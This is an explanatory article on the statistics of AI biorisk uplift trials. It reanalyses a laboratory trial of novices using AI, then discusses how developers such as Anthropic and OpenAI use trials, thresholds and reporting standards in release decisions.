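The trial's most promising result for AI was in cell culture, and its statistical significance depends on which participants the analysis includes. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every participant in their assigned arm, whether or not they followed the rules or finished. Hong and colleagues used this method for their main results, then repeated the comparison among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement.

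| Cell culture | Internet | Internet and AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) | 0.025 |

The two estimates are close, although only the second is significant at the 5% level. Subtracting one row from the other shows that 2 of the 12 irregular attenders in the internet arm and 2 of the 13 in the AI arm succeeded. The paper calls these 25 people non-completers, but the analysis evidently kept the successes they had already recorded. Leaving the irregular attenders out removes mostly failures from both arms, which raises both success rates and widens the gap.

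The second row estimates how much AI helps people who keep attending only if the attenders in the two arms are otherwise alike, and AI may have affected who attended. An earlier example showed that a model can look less helpful when frustrated controls quit. Dropout can also make a model look more helpful. Suppose a model has no effect on success, and 40 of 100 people in each arm would complete a task. Its bad advice drives away 20 of the AI users who would have failed, and nobody leaves the internet arm. The success rate is then 50% among the remaining 80 AI users and 40% among the 100 controls, so the model appears to add 10 percentage points.

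There is no sign of such a large imbalance here, since 64 people stayed in each arm. However, the definition of adherence depended slightly on success, because anyone who completed all five tasks before the end counted as adherent even if they attended fewer than 35 sessions. At most nine people could have qualified this way, because only nine completed even the core tasks.

In an intention-to-treat analysis, people who quit dilute the measured effect. The result for adherent participants may therefore interest someone worried about a determined attacker who would never quit, even though it is weaker evidence.

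Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary tasks would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither cell-culture result would meet it.

The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, with an interval from one to 11 days. This average counts people who never succeeded as taking all 53 days of the trial, so the difference combines faster success with more frequent success and does not mean that every AI user saved six days.

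### Progress through the steps

Most people failed the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also examined how far they got. They divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in cloning, more people in the AI arm reached it. Active Site's summary however reports this for 16 of 17 steps, not 21 of 22. Statistical models for each task estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress further.

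The steps are much weaker evidence than 21 or more heads in 22 fair coin tosses, which would happen about once in 180,000 attempts, because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reached the fourth step of a task had also reached the third, and the counts for all four tasks come from the same 153 people. An early lead can therefore appear again at every later step.

One step was also scored too leniently, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reports a reanalysis by the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND. In the cloning task, participants had to choose materials before starting the practical work. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, the trial recorded 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had also requested extra items. Their notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more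 used the wrong method.

That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original scoring. Much of the failure seems to have come from bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced plausible but wrong answers. The notebook figures cover only the AI arm, so they help explain why people failed but do not give a new estimate of uplift.

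### Pooling the five tasks

Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a Bayesian model. The model starts with a prior, a range of values considered plausible beforehand, and updates it using the data. The result includes a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the prior are right.

The model uses partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate towards the average for all tasks. Suppose the average gain is 5 points, and true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 5. If one task has a measured gain of 20 points with a standard error of 10, its estimate would move to 8 points. With a standard error of 2.5, it would move only to 17, because the model gives more weight to precise measurements.

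For the core sequence, the pooled model gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new, "typical" task of the same kind, it gave 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The 0.79 result happens to have the same upper limit, but it is for completing all three core tasks rather than succeeding at one hypothetical task.

The researchers pooled results across tasks because, they argue, nine completions of the core sequence contain very little information and the separate tasks contain much more. Their model allows the effect to vary between tasks and skill to vary between people. They chose it by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting (cross-validation), not by how much uplift it showed. Three alternative models gave broadly similar overall estimates.

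However, Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing that few people completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. Cross-validation also gave little reason to prefer pooling effects across tasks. The chosen model scored −309.0 and a version that estimated each task's effect separately scored −310.8 (higher is better), a tiny difference compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Both did clearly better than models that didn't allow for differences in people's skill, which scored about −363.

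Pooling also assumes that results on the easy tasks predict results on the hard ones. Pipetting and cell culture account for 217 of the 279 successes across the five tasks (78%) and contribute much of the information, although pipetting is not part of the core sequence. The effect of AI may be different for cloning, where AI users needed help with a planning problem that the models often got wrong. Five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks, so the estimate for a "typical" task also depends on the prior.

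The pooled estimate is a reasonable summary of the trial and a useful starting point for planning the next one, but it does not replace the main result.

### What experts expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

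| Median forecast of core-task completion | Internet | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but their median for the AI arm was only a third higher than their median for the internet arm. They seem mainly to have overestimated how easily novices can do laboratory work, rather than how much AI helps. With so few people in each group, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

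Even if the overall forecast had been right, the trial would have had about 76% power instead of the planned 90%, because the expected gap was 15 points rather than 22.

### Three readings of the result

Hindustan Times reported that AI provided "no significant uplift". This is correct if "significant" refers to the statistical test, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI made no difference, which the trial cannot show. The confidence interval includes a risk ratio of 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the completion rate. When a study has little chance of detecting an effect, failing to find one is only weak evidence that there is none.

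A second reading is that AI gave a modest benefit. The cell culture results, the step counts and the pooled estimate all suggest this. But they come from the same people, so they aren't independent, and most of the positive estimates have intervals that include the possibility of no effect. The evidence is strongest for cell culture, where AI users succeeded more often, sooner and with fewer attempts. Commentators should also distinguish progress through steps from task success. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in step-by-step advancement, but it is a ratio of task success rates.

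Modest effects on individual tasks can combine into a larger overall effect. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The combined effect would be smaller if the same people tended to succeed at every task, as they apparently did here.

The third reading is that the trial was too small to be informative. This is fair for its evidence on risk ratios, where the upper confidence limit is about 11 times the lower one. In the written-task study by Zhang and colleagues, the upper limit for the odds ratio was only 2.6 times the lower one, and the whole interval indicated a benefit.

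But the laboratory trial ruled out the large percentage-point gains that many people expected. Its interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, far below the 22 points in the plan and the 15 in the median forecast. The 95% interval for the AI arm's completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 AI users would have finished, instead of four.

The planned effect also corresponded to a risk ratio of 2.15, which is inside the interval that ends at 2.62. The trial therefore excluded the planned gain in percentage points but not the planned ratio, because the baseline was much lower than expected and doubling a low baseline adds few percentage points.

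The forecasters treated the result as informative but not decisive. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Of the three readings, a modest benefit on some tasks fits the evidence best, but it is still a hypothesis. There is stronger evidence that the mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

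#### Equivalence margins

Researchers who want to show that a model does not help need to choose an equivalence margin, the largest effect they would treat as unimportant. They set the margin before the study, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. In a study of dangerous capabilities, usually only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is that the model makes attackers more successful.

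Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit and set no such margin. The interval ends at 6.9 points, so the trial would have ruled out an important gain with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5. However, at a baseline of 6.6%, a 10-point margin would allow the success rate to more than double.

The sample-size formula also gives the number of people needed to rule out a gain of a given size, if that margin replaces the difference and both arms have the same true success rate. At a baseline of 6.6%, ruling out a 10-point gain takes about 97 people per arm, a doubling about 220, and a 5-point gain about 390. If the model does help a little, the study needs more people.

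### Repeating the trial with newer models

No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, though AI companies may have run trials privately or described them in the documents released with their models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a 100-task benchmark that month, but it tests how AI agents interpret laboratory data and involves no human participants.

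Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the 2025 trial and cope better with poor prompts, so they expect that future trials could find more uplift. The forecasters were more cautious. After learning the 2025 result, their median forecast for completion by AI users was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

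If these forecasts are right, an identical trial would probably produce another null result. Distinguishing 6.6% from 11% takes about 650 people per arm. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 1,300 people would cost $16 million, but the real figure would be lower because, according to the co-author, most of the costs are fixed. The co-author also says that letting existing participants use another model is straightforward, but that a separate arm of 76 people would add nearly 12,000 hours of laboratory work.

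### Gaining power without more people

Choosing a task of suitable difficulty is often the easiest way to improve a study. Suppose AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, as in the pooled estimate. Detecting this effect takes about 1,500 people per arm if 6.6% of controls succeed, but only about 80 if half do.

A pilot can help find such a task, but small pilots give only a rough estimate of the baseline. If 4 of 20 people succeed, the true rate could be from about 8% to 42%. Researchers should calculate the sample size for both the observed rate and the least favourable plausible rate. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or a longer trial that gives people more time to finish.

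Stratifying means sorting participants by a characteristic that predicts success, such as prior skill, and randomising within each group. Researchers then compare people of similar ability. If half the participants have a 10% chance of success and the other half a 40% chance, accounting for this difference reduces the variance by about 12%. The benefit can be larger for graded scores, where adjusting for a baseline test that has a correlation of 0.7 with the final score can cut the necessary sample by about half.

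Hong and colleagues stratified participants in the laboratory trial only by morning or afternoon session, to manage space. A reasoning test predicted success at cell culture, but participants took it at the end of the study, too late for its scores to be used to balance the arms. Hong and colleagues also tested whether reasoning ability, laboratory experience or experience with AI changed the effect, and found no evidence that they did. This null result is also weak, because even with the 153 people split into two equal groups, the trial would have had 80% power only for a difference in uplift of about 44 points.

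Measuring each person several times increases statistical power. If a person's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.4, averaging four tasks reduces the number of participants needed by about 45%. Having each person work both with and without AI could reduce the number by 70%, from 300 to 90, if everyone benefited about equally from AI. That design suits short written tasks better than laboratory skills, because people can't unlearn a technique before they switch conditions.

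Recording the furthest step each person reaches keeps information that a pass/fail result discards. If people's progress follows a bell-shaped curve and AI moves everyone forward by the same small amount, a pass mark that only 6.6% of people reach discards about 73% of the information about that movement. A pass/fail study would then need nearly four times as many participants as one that uses the full score. A repeat of the laboratory trial could register the furthest step reached as its main outcome and completion of the core tasks as a secondary one. The researchers would first need to correct the lenient scoring that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

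## Using the result to decide about a model

A developer about to release a model has to act even if readers disagree about what the laboratory trial showed. Besides the measured uplift, the decision requires someone to choose how much uplift would call for safeguards, judge how well the test task represents the real danger, and consider how bad each possible mistake would be.

### From a measured difference to a decision

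In the earlier example, 25 of 100 novices succeed with search and 40 of 100 succeed with search and a model. Suppose the task is to write a workable plan for something harmful, and the developer's actual concern is people carrying it out. Before the study, the developer decides to add safeguards if the model would let 8 more people in every 100 carry out such a plan. It estimates that 40% of people with a workable plan could do so. The threshold on the planning task is therefore a gain of 8/0.40 = 20 points.

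The measured gain is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28. The 20-point threshold is inside that interval, so the study neither rules out a gain of 20 points nor establishes one. A larger study may not be practical, because ruling out a 20-point gain would take about 1,340 people per arm if the true gain is 15 points.

The developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards, and that depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If every size of gain seemed equally plausible before the study, there is now about a 22% chance that the true gain exceeds 20 points. Adding safeguards is then better if releasing a dangerous model without them would do more than 3.5 times as much harm as adding them needlessly (0.78/0.22). Needless safeguards do some harm, such as blocking legitimate questions from scientists, but a biological attack could do far more than 3.5 times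 as much.

The 40% is the least reliable number in this calculation. If 60% of people with a workable plan could carry it out, the threshold would fall to 13 points and the estimate would be above it. If only 20% could, the threshold would rise to 40 points and the whole interval would be below it. Testing more people on the planning task would not make the percentage more reliable, because none of them attempts the real work. The model might also help people carry out the plan, which would justify a lower threshold. Developers should record the threshold and their reasoning before they see the result, because otherwise they could pick a percentage that justifies either decision.

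### Anthropic's planning trial of 2025

Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The model's system card, which reports Anthropic's tests and safeguards, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

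Such trials were unusual at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a human trial only for Anthropic.

The control group scored 25% on average, people with Opus 4 scored 63%, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic reports these results as ratios of 2.53 and 1.70. It considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable, and said that a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. (Anthropic calls the ratio "total uplift", but the comparison is with people who had the internet, so it is a form of differential uplift.)

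No model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial, because the control group scored 25%. Even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, or a difference of 0.75 if that is what "raw uplift" means. The trial could therefore have placed a model in the acceptable range or the uncertain range above it, but never in the range of significant risk. Under either measure, the threshold is reachable only if the control group scores 20% or less. A pilot of the control condition would probably have revealed the problem.

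The uncertainty is also hard to judge because Anthropic gives the scores as 25% ± 13%, 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11% but does not define the ± in its account of the trial. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for the ratios under three common meanings of ±, assuming nine people per group who worked separately.

| Meaning of ± | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
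| Standard deviation between people | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, the estimate is below 2.8 but the upper end of the range is above 2.8 in every row, as in the invented example. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections and added them as a precaution. Deloitte's specialists had also questioned the model directly and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, which the trial supports only if the ± is a standard deviation.

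Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so a score of 63% did not mean that 63% of the plans would have worked. Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real work because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. It says it is unsure how test uplift translates into real-world uplift, and uses a probabilistic model to make its best estimates. In response to the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such evaluations measure what developers are worried about.

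Anthropic had little evidence about practical work at the time. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the model to help.

### Human trials in the 2026 system cards

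Anthropic continued to run tests with people in 2026, but many of those tests had no group working without the model. The table includes the 2025 trial for comparison.

| Claude model and test | With the model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, weapon acquisition plan (May 2025) | 8–10 people | 8–10 people |
| Mythos Preview, virology protocol (April 2026) | 12 people | 6 people |
| Mythos Preview, attack scenario (April 2026) | 10 people | None described |
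| Mythos 5, chemistry plan (June 2026) | 7 people | 3 people |
| Mythos 5, attack scenario (June 2026) | 5 teams of three | None described |
| Mythos 5, crop protection plan (June 2026) | 6 teams of two | None described |
| Mythos 5.1, crop protection plan (September 2026) | 5 teams | None described |

The participants have also changed, from novices in the 2025 trial to people with doctorates in most of the 2026 tests. Anthropic also lists two human trials in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, one of them on a virology protocol.

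In the Mythos Preview protocol trial, Anthropic counted critical failures, any of which would have made the whole procedure fail. People with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for a group with Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. Anthropic had said it would treat the result as notable if the average fell below 1.8.

That threshold depends only on the score of the group with the model, not on the control group's score. If biologists with only the internet had averaged 1.5 failures, a useless model would have met the threshold. If they had averaged 15, a model that removed 10 failures would have missed it. An absolute threshold makes sense if the concern is whether anyone can do the task, but it doesn't measure how much the model helps.

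The small groups are also a problem. The control group in the chemistry trial had only three members, so one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result considerably. Anthropic reports a significant gain over this group.

For its higher threshold, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In the most relevant test, six teams used Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams.

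Anthropic says this suggests the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. But every team had the model, so we can't tell from the exercise how much the two kinds of team would have differed without it. If all six teams had been equally good, two generalist teams would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. When Anthropic used a similar exercise to test Mythos 5.1 three months later, the specialist teams did slightly better.

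Graders estimated that the strategies from the June exercise would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it. Anthropic understandably relied on an estimate, since a control arm might have had to work for months to test this, but the graders who made it already knew what the teams had produced.

The final decisions also rely heavily on expert judgement. Specialists question the model and rate its help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. With so few raters, the choice of experts can affect the outcome as much as the model does. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It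 still restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities.

The evidence on OpenAI's models also includes model-only tests and expert judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggers additional safeguards. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the outside tester SecureBio, describes knowledge tests of the largest model, with scores from PhD-level experts for context, and tests of multi-step work. SecureBio's scientists also questioned the model. None of these methods compares people who have the model with people who don't.

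Anthropic's system cards still include human trials, but much of the evidence in them now comes from expert ratings and tests of the model alone. These methods are faster, and a specialist may notice a dangerous answer that an average score would hide. They can't replace a control arm, because an expert who says that a model would help a novice is making a prediction. Such predictions can be very wrong, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial were.

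### Whether gains to novices or experts matter more

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might provide "novice uplift", according to Fortune (2025). Much of the public research, including the laboratory trial, also focuses on novices. Some critics think novices are the wrong group to study.

They argue that experts will benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, experts may have been benefiting for years. Past attackers have also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. On this view, the most worrying people already have some expertise and lack one or two pieces of knowledge.

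The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have a doctorate in biology, and one person in a million in either group would attempt a mass attack. That gives about 300 potential attackers without the doctorate and 0.2 with it, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. If a model raised the novices' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, it would have to raise the experts' chance by 15 points to add as many successful attacks.

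This calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to attack and would do equal harm, so it isn't conclusive. But it does show that a novice trial can miss a gain that matters. No practical trial could detect a gain of 0.01 points, so a null result among novices can't show which group adds more risk.

The evidence on who gains more is mixed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more chemistry expertise, which supports the critics. But specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this impression might arise because people miss errors outside their own field. The testers of Mythos 5.1 similarly noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

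Expert trials are also harder to run. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, points out that experts are harder to recruit, that success in novel research is harder to define and that dangerous research needs closer oversight. Experts also vary more in skill, so each might have to work both with and without a model, which requires two tasks of similar difficulty.

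The choice of participants depends on the decision. A developer considering safeguards against amateurs needs a trial with novices. Researchers now know from the 2025 trial how rarely novices succeed with the internet alone, so the next such trial will be easier to interpret. A developer who wants early warning should test people with partial expertise, since they are likely to benefit before complete beginners do.

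### Trials that take longer than a release

Righetti argues that the laboratory trial's cost of $1.9 million is a smaller obstacle than it seems. He estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and models tend to surpass experts on such tests within months. The shortage of people who can run these trials is a bigger problem, because this one took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

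Timing is harder to fix, as the four frontier launches during the trial showed. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. They could once rule out some risks by showing that a model did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but models now beat the experts on most of them.

The twice-yearly trials that Righetti proposes would check whether the cheaper tests still predict what people can do. Suppose a model that scores 60 on a benchmark gives novices an uplift of 3 points in a January trial, and a model that scores 80 gives them 12 points in July. A developer with a new model that scores 70 might expect an uplift of about 7 or 8 points. Two trials are too few to establish the relationship between score and uplift, and each has a margin of error, but without any trials the developer would not know whether a score of 70 means an uplift of 1 point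 or 30. The method also fails once every new model scores close to 100, because the scores would be nearly the same even if the uplifts differed.

The proposal works only if a developer can reverse a release. If a trial shows a problem with a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a developer who plans to publish the weights needs to run the trial before release.

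Righetti also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary. Filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took months to develop, so a developer who starts after a worrying result must either delay the release or accept the risk of releasing the model without them. Using filters early also gives the developer time to adjust them so that they block fewer legitimate questions. But the developer still needs to decide in advance which trial result would make the safeguards required.

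### Carrying a result to a newer model

Because trials are slow, developers often have to apply a result from one model to another. A finding of little uplift goes out of date quickly. RAND found no significant effect with 2023 models, while Anthropic's 2025 trial used a similar planning task and found much higher scores with Claude. The tasks, graders and participants differed, so the contrast does not measure how much the models improved, but it shows that nobody should have relied on the earlier result in 2025.

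A finding of substantial uplift is safer to apply to later models, because a more capable model will usually help at least as much. But in Anthropic's virology protocol trials, people with Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group with Opus 4.5. The groups were small and the earlier one had four days instead of three, so the newer model may not have been worse, but the results do not show that it was better.

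Developers also use a stronger model as an upper limit for a weaker one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. By September, Anthropic was saying it may omit uplift trials for such models because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment.

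This reasoning is sound if the stronger model was tested in a good trial and is stronger at the task in question. A model with a lower overall score could still be better at explaining things to beginners. Mythos 5, for example, scored 0.77 on one written virology test, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skip small steps and sees no real loss of ability. But a novice may not be able to fill in a skipped step as an expert can, so the model that is better for experts could be worse for novices.

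Even a trial of a new model may use a different version from the one the public gets. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used the final model in the crop protection exercise but ran the chemistry and attack-scenario trials on an earlier version without safeguards. It expected the two versions to have similar abilities but did not compare them directly. Running the same automated tests on both would be an easy way to check, and Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview.

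Some parts of an old study stay useful longer than others. The control group's success rate helps in planning the next trial, as long as the task, participants and search tools are similar. Researchers can also re-mark old answers. When Deloitte changed its marking scheme for the planning trial, it applied the new scheme to the results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gave a ratio of 1.53. Otherwise, nobody could have told whether Opus 4's higher ratio came from the model or from the change in marking.

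### What outsiders need in order to judge a result

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, was written for tests of models alone, but much of it also applies to human trials. It asks developers to report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how uncertain the scores are. They should also say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release and whether anyone involved disagreed.

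*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) sets out 33 guidelines for human trials. It suggests that a sound claim should fit into one sentence that names the people, task, type of AI access, comparison, outcome, effect with its interval, and study length. For the laboratory trial, that sentence might be: "Among 153 adults with little laboratory experience, adding mid-2025 AI models to internet access changed completion of the core tasks by −1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −10 to 7) over eight weeks." Claims about other people, tasks or models need further evidence.

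Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 trial would not quite fill that sentence.

| What readers need | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Participants | Novices hired through two named firms, in groups of 8–10, with no further background |
| Assignment | A "controlled trial", with no mention of random assignment |
| Model | Claude without safeguards, with extended thinking and research tools |
| Grading | Deloitte, using a detailed rubric, with no mention of blinding or agreement between graders |
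| Uncertainty | A ± with no definition |
| Threshold | Ratios of 2.8 and 5, or a raw uplift of 0.8, with no date |

The guidelines also rank studies by how far others can check them. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the next level, they share their data and materials, and at the one above that, an independent party verifies them. At the highest level, other people repeat the analysis or the study. Studies that make stronger claims should reach higher levels.

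The guidelines call for a p-value below 0.005 before anyone makes a new claim about AI's effects, which fits safety decisions poorly. Like a correction for multiple comparisons, this threshold reduces false alarms but makes a dangerous effect easier to miss, so a developer who wants to rule out harm should still rely on the interval. The threshold would also raise the sample in the running example from 150 to about 250 people per arm. According to the paper, nobody has yet shown that following the framework improves research.

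Developers can't safely publish every detail of a biological weapons trial, because a task description or marking scheme could help an attacker. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results for this reason, but says it shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body alongside the results.

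Much of the information missing from the table above would be safe to publish, however. An attacker would learn nothing about biology from the number of people in each group, how they were assigned, or what a ± means. If a threshold has to stay secret, an independent body could still confirm that the developer set it before seeing the results and that it was possible to reach given the control group's score.
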